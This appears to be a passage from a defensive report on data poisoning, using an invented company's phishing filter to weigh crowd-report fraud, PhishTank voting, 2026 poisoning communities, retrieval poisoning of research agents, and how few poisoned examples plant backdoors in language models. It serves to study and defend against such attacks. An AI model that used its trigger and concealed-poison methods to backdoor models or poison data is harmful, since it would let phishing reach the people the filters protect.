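Spammers also used bots to vote "not spam" from compromised accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found this in *Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of votes at a large webmail provider. The researchers' detection method, which looks for clusters of accounts, flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Blocking votes from newly created accounts would not have stopped attackers who had taken over established ones.

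Google has seen similar attempts on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The NIST catalogue dates the attacks it describes on Gmail's training to around 2016, so the two sources may describe different incidents. Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, doesn't give the number of false reports or their effect on the filter, so his account is good evidence that attackers try this, but not of how often they succeed.

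Bursztein recommends limiting the share of training data that a small group of users or internet addresses can contribute. He also suggests running a new filter on the same traffic as the old one to see how much their decisions differ, and releasing the new filter only if it handles a fixed set of curated examples correctly. He warns that people also file false reports against legitimate content, for instance to harm a competitor. At the invented company, someone might report a rival supplier's invoices as phishing.

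The security company Kaspersky writes on its research site, Securelist, that it considers poisoning far more dangerous than evasion for one of its anti-spam models, because outsiders can't query that model directly but might still influence its training data.

These accounts do not show how much a single user's report counts in a large provider's filter today. Providers have a reason to keep that secret, and Bursztein advises letting attackers learn as little as possible about a filter.

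### Crowd votes on phishing sites

PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, is easier to study because it publishes records of its votes. Anyone can submit a suspicious address, and registered users vote on whether it is phishing. In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton analysed 200,908 addresses submitted between February and September 2007. A total of 3,798 users took part and cast 881,511 votes.

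PhishTank users cast an average of 232 votes each, but most voted only a few times. The most active voted more than 100,000 times, and 25 moderators cast 74% of all votes. A majority vote protects against one dishonest person if everybody has about the same influence, but on PhishTank, an attacker who took over one very active account could have affected many decisions.

PhishTank's voters were usually right, but some of their mistakes were serious. The researchers found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed. In 39 of them, voters had classified legitimate sites, including eBay's main site, as phishing. Twelve of the 42 original decisions had been unanimous. There may have been more reversals, because PhishTank replaced old decisions without keeping a public record.

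Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, but 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. Moore and Clayton also looked at 161 users whose votes were mostly on disputed addresses. These users had voted on the same addresses about 90 times as often as chance would predict. Moore and Clayton thought they were more likely to be honest people making the same mistakes than to be working together. The company should therefore not accuse employees of collusion just because they make the same false reports.

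Simple rules meant to stop bad voters can also restrict good ones. A limit on votes per user would restrict the most active users, and an attacker could avoid it by registering more accounts. Banning users after a fixed number of mistakes could also exclude useful contributors. PhishTank's most active submitter, an anti-phishing organisation, had the most rejected submissions (578), but these were only about 0.6% of the addresses it sent. Banning everyone with an error rate above 5% would have excluded 44% of submitters and lost 8,433 valid phishing addresses.

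PhishTank's developers said they gave more weight to votes from users with a good record. But 97% of the submissions with a final decision were phishing, so anyone who voted "phishing" every time would have looked accurate. A better measure would be each user's accuracy calculated separately for "phishing" and "legitimate" votes.

Moore and Clayton suggested relying only on PhishTank's moderators during a suspected attack. They also compared PhishTank with a company whose employees checked suspicious sites. PhishTank took about 16 hours longer on average to confirm ordinary phishing sites on both lists.

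### 120 false reports among 6,000

The same trade-offs apply to the invented company's 6,000 staff reports. Suppose an attacker controls four accounts and each reports 30 phishing messages as "legitimate", for a total of 120 false reports. Five honest employees who handle suppliers' mail send 200 reports each, and another 976 employees send five each.

If every report counts equally, the 120 false reports make up 2% of the staff reports and 0.24% of all 50,000 training messages. A cap limits how many reports the company uses from each account.

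Weighting by past accuracy keeps every report but multiplies its loss during training by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a report with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much. The company could base this weight on earlier reports that its own annotators have checked:

weight = (correct reports + 1) ÷ (checked reports + 2)

An account with no checked reports gets a weight of 0.5. If the five heavy reporters each got 190 out of 200 checked reports right, they each get a weight of about 0.95. If the other 976 employees each got four out of five right, they each get about 0.71. The attacker's four accounts each get 0.5 if they are new, or about 0.94 if they belong to trusted employees who each got 48 out of 50 right before the attacker took over their accounts.

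| Rule | Influence of the 120 false reports | Influence of the heavy reporters' 1,000 reports | False reports' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report counts equally | 120 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Cap of 20 per account | 80 | 100 | 1.6% |
| Cap of 5 per account | 20 | 25 | 0.4% |
| Accuracy weighting, attacker has new accounts | 60 | 946 | 1.3% |
| Accuracy weighting, attacker has trusted accounts | 113 | 946 | 2.5% |

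The cap of 20 removes a third of the false reports but 90% of the reports from honest heavy reporters. The cap of five removes far more of the false reports, but also nearly all of the heavy reporters' reports. An attacker with 24 accounts could still get all 120 false reports past the cap of five by sending five from each account.

Accuracy weighting is much better for honest employees who report often. If the attacker uses new accounts, it also halves the influence of the false reports. But if the attacker has taken over trusted accounts, the false reports have a larger share of the influence than they would without weighting, because the weighting reduces the influence of most other employees. Occasional reporters lose influence only because the company has checked too few of their reports.

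The company has an advantage over PhishTank because it knows who its reporters are. It can weight reports by each reporter's accuracy and have an annotator check any sudden batch of "legitimate" reports before training on them. The check would briefly delay reports from honest people who report often, but it would not reduce their influence.

### The poisoning communities of 2026

Since January 2026, groups of volunteers have openly tried to poison AI training data. They want to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

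The Poison Fountain project offers text for website owners to feed to web crawlers. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says that people directly involved in developing AI conceived it. A blog post on bubbles.town says only that the founders of the related Reddit community claim to be industry insiders. The post also reports the community's goal of serving crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. Developers may discard much of that text before training.

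*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes most Poison Fountain text as written in the style of technical documentation. The paper compares text from such tools with real documents and three published attacks to test which kinds of poison get through data-cleaning filters. Text that gets through could reach a model, but it wouldn't necessarily change the model's behaviour.

Another Reddit community, r/poisonai, has 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members spread a false story that President Trump had died of rabies, and the story appeared for a time in the AI summaries in DuckDuckGo's search engine. An academic interviewed by AdNews called such attacks "pretty effective". The more likely explanation is that the search engine put recent posts into its summary, which doesn't require retraining the model, although AdNews describes the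 language model as absorbing the story. DuckDuckGo's summary appears to have been corrected since.

Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments across the site, but that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the community was clearly satire. A developer who downloads Reddit posts therefore can't rely on Reddit's moderators to remove deliberate falsehoods.

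The evidence that propaganda can get into training material is stronger. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl found articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian sites, and further signs that language models had ingested such content. But a developer's filters may remove an article found in a crawl, and an article that passes them may not influence the model.

Graf and colleagues tested these later steps with web comments and showed that planted text could bias models they trained themselves. They caution that commercial developers may crawl and filter the web differently. Their experiments make the poisoning communities' aims more plausible, but there is no public evidence that Poison Fountain or r/poisonai has changed a commercial model through its training.

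### Poisoned search results

People often describe poisoned search results as poisoned training data. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, for example, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Developers do not normally retrain a large model that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the page through a web search.

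Many AI systems now search the web before answering and add what they find to the user's question. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's parameters. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied retrieval in research agents, which run many searches and write an answer with citations. For 176 questions, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages often appeared for different questions on a topic, so an attacker could choose a page to alter without knowing exactly what users would ask.

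The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to a page's short description, without posting anything online. When an agent received the altered description, its answer mentioned the invented name in 38–51% of cases, depending on the agent. Across all runs, including those in which the page did not come up, the rate was 22–37%. In one test, an agent recommended a fictitious restaurant near Austin, Texas, and cited the Reddit page with the altered description as its source.

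These results can't be applied directly to commercial agents, which the researchers could not test without putting false information on the live web. But they found that user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

The agent never mentioned the invented name in its answers when it had not received the altered text. Deleting such a post should therefore end its effect once search engines have dropped their saved copies, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Deleting the post is too late if a developer has already trained on it, just as it is too late to revert a Wikipedia edit after a dump has included it.

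The hypothetical filter doesn't search the web, so a Reddit post can affect it only through training. If the company later connects the filter to a research agent that looks up unfamiliar senders, a phisher could influence its decisions by posting praise for a fake supplier. To check whether a search result caused a wrong decision, the company could rerun the message with search turned off.

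## Judging how many poisoned examples would be enough

The 120 false reports in the previous example made up only 0.24% of the invented company's training messages. Some attacks would do no harm with so small a share, but a backdoor might still work. In several experiments, a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to plant one, and large amounts of clean data hardly raised the number needed.

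### Why the loss rewards a rare rule

Suppose 50 of the company's 50,000 messages are phishing messages that contain a trigger and are falsely labeled "legitimate". A filter that ignores the trigger might give each of them a 1% probability of being legitimate. The loss would then be 4.6 per message, or 230 for all 50.

The filter could reduce this loss by learning that the trigger means "legitimate". At 99% confidence, that rule cuts the loss on the 50 poisoned messages from 230 to 0.5, and it adds no loss elsewhere because no other message contains the trigger. Becoming more lenient towards all phishing would increase the total loss. If the filter lowered its probability of phishing from 99% to 95% on all these messages, the loss would fall by about 80 on the poisoned messages but rise by about 1,030 on the 25,000 correctly labelled phishing messages.

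Clean messages do little to stop the filter from learning this rule. In a simple classifier with one weight per word, only messages that contain a word change its weight. The 50 poisoned messages all push the trigger's weight in the same direction, and no clean messages contain the trigger to offset them. A model such as DistilBERT shares parameters among all words, so clean messages can also affect how it handles the trigger, but learning the rule still lowers its training loss.

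Manoj and Blum call a model's room for such extra rules its memorization capacity. They start from a classifier that is right about all ordinary data and consider groups of inputs that never occur there, such as phishing messages with the trigger. The capacity is the largest number of separate groups to which the same type of model could give any labels it liked without changing an answer on ordinary data. If the trigger creates at least one such group, a backdoor is possible, and the following number of poisoned examples is enough:

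m ≥ C × (V + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Here V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the type of model can fit; ε is the share of triggered messages on which the backdoor may fail; δ is the probability that the whole attack fails; and C is a constant. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned share can be vanishingly small. Clean accuracy can stay high because the backdoored classifier labels ordinary messages correctly, and an ordinary test set contains only such messages.

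For a classifier that adds up weighted features, the capacity is at least the number of features minus the number of dimensions that ordinary data occupies. A filter with weights for 30,000 words, of which ordinary mail uses 29,000, would have a capacity of at least 1,000. Manoj and Blum also describe linear classifiers whose ordinary data fills the whole space of possible inputs. These have zero capacity, so the attack cannot work on them.

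The proofs assume that some classifier of the chosen type labels everything correctly and that training finds one with no errors on the training set. For a large neural network, V is also too big for the formula to give a useful number. The theory explains why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training set, but finding out how many are enough takes experiments.

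### Poison that never names its target

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* that poisoned examples need not contain the phrase that later causes the error. They picked ordinary phrases, such as the title of a James Bond film, and tried to make a model misjudge any text that mentioned them. Users who knew nothing of the attack would then trigger the error.

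To build the examples, the researchers labelled negative sentences about the film as positive. A program then replaced one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until no token of the title remained. It chose each replacement by estimating how one step of training on the new sentence would change the model's answers about the film. An attacker would not know the victim's parameters, so the program averaged its estimates over several models. The finished sentences were often garbled, but a search for the title would not have found them.

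| Task | Training examples | Poison that names the phrase | Poison that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 67,439 | 100% success with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples, for the film title |
| Writing comments about a phone | About 50,000 | Negative comments appear from about 50 examples | Nearly 20% negative comments with 150 examples |
| Translating German into English | 160,239 | 100% success with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with 150 examples |

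In the translation task, the researchers made the model translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". They allowed the word "coffee" in the concealed examples and repeated some of them to reach 150. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94.8% to no lower than 94.7%.

Fifty examples are 0.07% of the 67,439 items in the review data, but most of those items are fragments of longer sentences. Fifty would be 0.7% of the roughly 7,000 full sentences. The effect also depended on the length of training, because the attack was still gaining strength after ordinary accuracy had risen quickly and levelled off. Stopping early would have weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy somewhat. But a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop.

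### A fixed share or a fixed count

Wallace and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results fit two hypotheses. The first is that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training set. If 50 poisoned messages are just enough among 50,000 (0.1%), the attacker would need 500 among 500,000. The second is that the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned messages, so 50 would still be enough among 500,000 (0.01%). If the second hypothesis is right, collecting more clean messages does not protect the company.

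The fixed share is the better guide when clean messages contain the feature the attacker wants to exploit. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 101 spam emails raised the score of a supplier's name from 0 to 0.83 because only 20 legitimate emails contained the name. With ten times as much clean mail, 200 legitimate emails would contain it, and the same 101 spam emails would raise the score only to 0.34. The attacker would need about 1,010 to reach 0.83 again. Similarly, someone who wants the filter to pass fake notices from a well-known payroll provider has to outweigh any correctly labelled phishing that already imitates that provider, whereas someone who uses a rare trigger has little or no correctly labelled mail to outweigh.

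In theoretical work, both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data matter. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) derives a bound in which the probability that a backdoor fails shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, while the loss of clean accuracy grows with their share. The bound assumes that each poisoned example has an independent effect. In the simplified model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a larger poisoned share strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can reduce the response to a strong one.

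### The 250-document result

The largest test of the two hypotheses is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

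The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

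The researchers did not test any number of poisoned examples between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be anywhere in that range. It could also vary somewhat with model size without that variation appearing in the results.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. It needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

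The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what the invented company does. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results in a formula, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

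attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one should not be used far outside that range.

The result was similar with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The language-switching backdoor took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it from the highest to the lowest setting raised the number needed in the smallest dataset from 20 to 90.

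All three backdoors produced simple and obvious behaviour: gibberish, a change of language, or compliance with a request the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues say it is unknown whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues trained was much smaller than the leading commercial models, and that their result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a model of commercial size to steal data.

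Poisoning can also achieve subtler aims, though the minimum number of poisoned examples they require is unclear. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes poisoning that makes a model mention a chosen name in one kind of writing task while it behaves normally in others. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

### Tests and challenges from 2026

Later experiments also support the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but they produce very different thresholds. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes a software agent, a program that carries out tasks with a language model, take a hidden extra action. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor reached their 90% success mark with fewer than 750 poisoned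 examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

This is a weaker test of the fixed count than Souly and colleagues' because the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, but it shows that 250 poisoned examples is not a universal threshold. Chance also mattered near the boundary, where four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

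The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 activated that rarely.

The experiment closest to a phishing filter needed far fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a classifier that flags attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The clean training set had only 546 examples. With 10 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time, and with 25 it succeeded 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs was about 96% in both cases. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and one with 7 billion needed only about 15 poisoned examples.

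Lelle's results also fit the idea of spare capacity. He used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor's average success rate was 53% with the smallest add-on and 100% with two larger ones. Clean accuracy hardly differed, so the smallest add-on apparently had enough capacity for the task but not for a reliable backdoor too. The study is a single-author preprint that used 60 malicious test messages and did not vary the amount of clean data.

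Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) challenge both hypotheses in *Homeopathic Learning*, because in their experiments, adding clean data made a fixed amount of poison more effective. In one experiment, they trained a model on 600 poisoned examples that contained a user's name and an outdated bird name, hoping that the user's name would make the model write as if it lived in the 19th century. With the poisoned examples alone, it did so in 8.1% of its answers to that user. When they added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users to the same 600, the rate rose to 71.9%.

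The clean examples seem to help by providing a contrast. If every training example is about birds and also contains the user's name, the model can't learn which of the two goes with the old-fashioned style. Clean examples about birds without the user's name show that the style goes with the name. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect, and too few poisoned examples produced little effect however much clean data there was.

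A phishing filter's training set already contains this contrast, because thousands of its correctly labelled phishing messages lack the trigger. The jump that Clarke and colleagues saw when they went from no clean data to some may therefore not occur. Their results are still a reason not to rely on adding phishing messages to dilute a backdoor. They also mean a suspicious batch may look harmless if the company trains a test model on that batch alone.

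The experiment by Souly and colleagues with Llama included a similar contrast, pairing each poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The hundredfold increase was in ordinary, harmless instructions, so it doesn't show what happens when only the closely matched clean examples increase.

### A number for the invented filter

| Experiment | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data in the experiment |
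|---|---|---|
| Lelle, security classifier | About 15–25, depending on the model | 546 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 | About 1,000–100,000 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, training from scratch | More than 100, at most 250 | 6–260 billion tokens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, hidden action | About 750–1,000 | 795–3,181 examples |

None of these thresholds can be applied directly to the company's filter. Lelle's 25 examples were about 4.4% of the training set. An attacker would need about 2,200 of the company's 50,000 messages if the share matters, but only 25 if the count does. The fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues favour the lower end of that range, as does the fact that a backdoor only has to switch the filter from one of its two possible outputs to the other. But the learning rate, the trigger and the size of the model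 could all move the threshold.

For planning, the company should assume that 50 messages with a rare trigger might be enough and that 250 probably would be. These numbers are a cautious guess based on other tasks. They imply that someone who can add a few dozen falsely labelled reports might be able to plant a backdoor, as well as the hub uploader. The company should not apply the same numbers to an attack meant to ruin the filter's overall accuracy, because those poisoned messages would have to counteract what the filter learns from all the clean mail.

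### Whether later clean training removes inherited poison

The company might also inherit a backdoor from its pretrained language model, then fine-tune that model on clean messages. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change the model's response to a rare trigger much if none of the messages contains it. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in BERT's parameters and then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, as an unsuspecting user would. The model still classified 100% of negative reviews with the trigger as positive, compared with 4.2% for an untampered model. Both models were about equally accurate on clean reviews.

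Kurita and colleagues' attack worked even when they prepared it with reviews from a different dataset. In one such test, the success rate of a simple version fell to 14.5%, but a version designed to withstand fine-tuning stayed at 99.8% or higher. They also attacked spam detection, using Enron mail for the clean fine-tuning. But their attacker publishes the altered model, and so has far more control than someone who can only edit Wikipedia. A backdoor's location in the network may also matter. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning tends to erase backdoors in the later layers, while those planted in the first layers survive.

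Poison that arrives only as training examples seems easier to remove in at least some cases. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, up to 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Further clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. Training the models to answer German questions in English worked much faster, but those examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a company can't easily write such examples if it doesn't know what the backdoor does.

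Other backdoors partly survive clean fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its hidden instructions when the input has a certain length. After clean fine-tuning on a news classification task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

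*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied how ordinary fine-tuning affects various agent backdoors and found results ranging from complete erasure to full persistence. The fine-tuning method may be part of the reason. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proposes a modified version of LoRA to address its failure to overwrite inherited backdoors. A company that uses LoRA to save computing power should not assume that LoRA removes backdoors as well as full fine-tuning would.

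None of these experiments tested whether poisoned web text can affect a phishing filter built on the resulting language model. Such an attack is also harder because the model has no "phishing" or "legitimate" label until the company fine-tunes it. The planted text would have to change how the model represents certain messages in a way that later favours one label. The 250-document result does not show that this would work, though fine-tuning on clean data would not rule it out.

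## Measuring the damage to a phishing filter

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers poisoned the training data of a phishing-email filter and measured how much more phishing got through. The closest experiments deal with ordinary spam and security alerts, and in one described as "data poisoning", the researchers did not alter any training data. The damage to the invented company's filter therefore has to be estimated from assumptions.

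### A backdoored spam filter

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) trained a small neural network on the SpamAssassin collection. After they removed unusable messages, 1,045 spam and 4,031 legitimate emails remained, and they used 70% of these for training. They added a short trigger text to 10% of the training spam and labelled those messages legitimate, which poisoned about 73 emails, or 2% of the training set. They ran the experiment five times with each of two triggers.

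| Test | Filter trained on clean data | Backdoored filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary mail | 97.2–97.4% | 97.9% |
| Spam with the trigger that passes | 12% and 25% | 100% and 99% |

The triggers helped spam get through even without poisoning. A clean filter missed about 6% of ordinary spam, but 12% of spam with the first trigger and 25% with the second. The poisoning therefore raised the miss rate by about 88 percentage points for the first trigger and 75 for the second.

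Roychoudhury and Veldanda did not test smaller amounts of poison, so their results don't show how few poisoned emails would have been enough. They also gave the attacker control of the whole training process. They suggest that providers such as Google, which train their own filters, may be less exposed than small businesses that outsource some of the work. The invented company trains its own filter but gets 80% of its messages from a hub, which is one of the routes for poisoning they describe.

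### Testing on unfamiliar messages

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) use "data poisoning" to mean training a filter on one dataset and testing it on another. They didn't change any message or label. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT on three collections: 33,092 Enron emails, about half of them spam; 2,827 emails from LingSpam, most of them from a linguists' mailing list; and 5,572 text messages. The table gives each model's accuracy after two passes through the training data, with GPT-2 first and BERT second.

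| Trained on | Tested on Enron | Tested on LingSpam | Tested on text messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 98.8% / 98.9% | 76.2% / 86.2% | 38.0% / 30.8% |
| LingSpam | 78.3% / 70.4% | 99.0% / 99.7% | 70.9% / 28.4% |
| Text messages | 53.7% / 53.1% | 78.8% / 27.7% | 99.3% / 97.9% |

The "before" figures are for models trained and tested on messages from the same collection. Accuracy was lower whenever the collections differed, but the type of error varied. After training on Enron, BERT caught all the spam among the text messages but also flagged 80% of the legitimate ones. GPT-2 trained on text messages missed 67% of the spam in LingSpam. Its accuracy there was 78.8%, below the 83% it would have scored by labelling every email legitimate.

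These losses occur when a filter is used on unfamiliar mail. An attacker could cause similar losses by uploading a dataset nothing like a company's real messages, but the company would probably notice the first time it tested the filter on its own mail. That test would not reveal a backdoor unless the company's mail contained the trigger.

### Poisoned models that sort security alerts

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) altered training data. They fine-tuned two open language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. Monitoring software produces these alerts when, for example, a suspicious program runs on an employee's computer.

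The researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 of them benign. They then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all falsely labelled benign, and trained the models on 90% of the combined set. The training data therefore included roughly 90 poisoned examples, about 9% of the total. The researchers tested the attack on another 100 malicious alerts from Alice.

| Model | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts labelled benign |
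|---|---|---|
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3, not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned models may have stopped detecting malicious alerts from any user, not just Alice, which would make them useless in general. This is a simpler explanation than the reliable backdoor Karlsen and Eilertsen describe, and it also fits the numbers. About 85% of the original alerts were benign, so a model that labelled every alert benign would score close to the 82.7% that both poisoned models got. The untuned Qwen3 model scored the remaining 17.3%, as if it had labelled every alert malicious. The paper gives no separate figure for malicious alerts from other users, which would settle the question.

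The attack was also easier to detect than the comparison with the untuned models suggests. Llama scored more than 13 percentage points lower after poisoned fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning. A team that had trained a clean version would have noticed the drop, but a team that downloaded only the poisoned model might have seen only the improvement from 18%. Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts were simplified and identically structured, unlike real security logs.

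### What a backdoor could cost each day

Suppose a company's filter handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1%, or 10,000, are phishing. It normally catches 98% of the phishing and misses 200 messages. Then an attacker with a working backdoor sends 500 of the 10,000 phishing messages, all containing the trigger, and 95% of them get past the filter.

missed = P × [(1 − s) × (1 − r) + s × a]

Here P is the number of phishing messages, s the campaign's share of them, r the normal catch rate and a the attack success rate:

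10,000 × (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 190 + 475 = 665

The true catch rate falls from 98% to 93.35%, so more than three times as many phishing messages get through. The catch rate on the clean test set stays at 98%, because none of its messages contain the trigger. Without the backdoor, the filter would have missed only 10 of the campaign's 500 messages, so the backdoor caused 465 of the misses.

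The result depends heavily on the size of the campaign. With 50 messages a day, total misses would rise only to about 247, which could easily look like normal variation. With 2,000, they would rise to 2,060, and the catch rate would drop to 79.4%. Still, 50 convincing messages to the people who approve payments could cost more than 2,000 sent at random.

The company could estimate the true catch rate by labelling a random sample of live mail, but phishing is so rare that this takes a lot of work. Only about one message in 100 is phishing, so annotators would have to read around 40,000 messages to find 400 phishing messages.

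### Why people notice false alarms sooner

An availability attack could instead make the filter block more legitimate mail. The company receives 990,000 legitimate messages a day. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the filter blocks 9,900 of them a day, up from 990.

| Daily result | Before | Backdoored campaign | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages missed | 200 | 665 | 200 |
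| Legitimate messages blocked | 990 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Share of blocked messages that are phishing | 91% | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy across all mail | 99.88% | 99.83% | 98.99% |

Senders and recipients expect the 8,910 extra blocked messages to arrive, and some will ask what happened to an invoice or a meeting invitation. Whoever checks the quarantine will find that half of it is legitimate mail. An ordinary test set would also reveal the problem, because false alarms among 1,000 legitimate messages would rise from about one to about ten.

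People who receive a phishing message that the filter missed have less reason to complain. Some delete it without reporting it, and those it deceives may not find out until they have lost money or a password. If employees reported one in ten missed phishing messages, the company would receive about 67 reports a day during the backdoored campaign, compared with 20 before. Someone who counted the reports could see the increase, but might mistake it for a week with more phishing than usual.

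A slow availability attack could go unnoticed for a while. If the false-positive rate rose a little with each retraining, the company might blame new suppliers or a change in how employees write.

### When the test set comes from the same download

If a company holds out part of a poisoned downloaded dataset as its test set, the filter's score can be too high or too low, depending mainly on whether the false labels follow a pattern the filter can learn.

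Suppose 250 of the 40,000 hub messages are phishing messages with a trigger, falsely labelled legitimate. The company keeps 8,000 messages for testing. Of these, 4,000 are labelled legitimate, including about 50 poisoned ones. The company then compares the backdoored filter with a sound one trained elsewhere. Both have a false-positive rate of 0.1% on genuinely legitimate mail, or about four false alarms each among the other 3,950 messages.

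The sound filter correctly flags 49 of the 50 poisoned messages, but the test counts these as false alarms because the messages are labeled legitimate. The filter therefore appears to have 53 false alarms, a rate of 1.3%. The backdoored filter passes most of the poisoned messages and appears to have about six false alarms, a rate of 0.16%. A company that relied on this test would choose the backdoored filter.

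False labels without a pattern can make a filter look worse than it is. If an attacker flipped 4% of the labels at random, even a perfect filter would score only about 96% on test messages from the same download. The company might then discard a filter that had learned the task well despite the bad labels.

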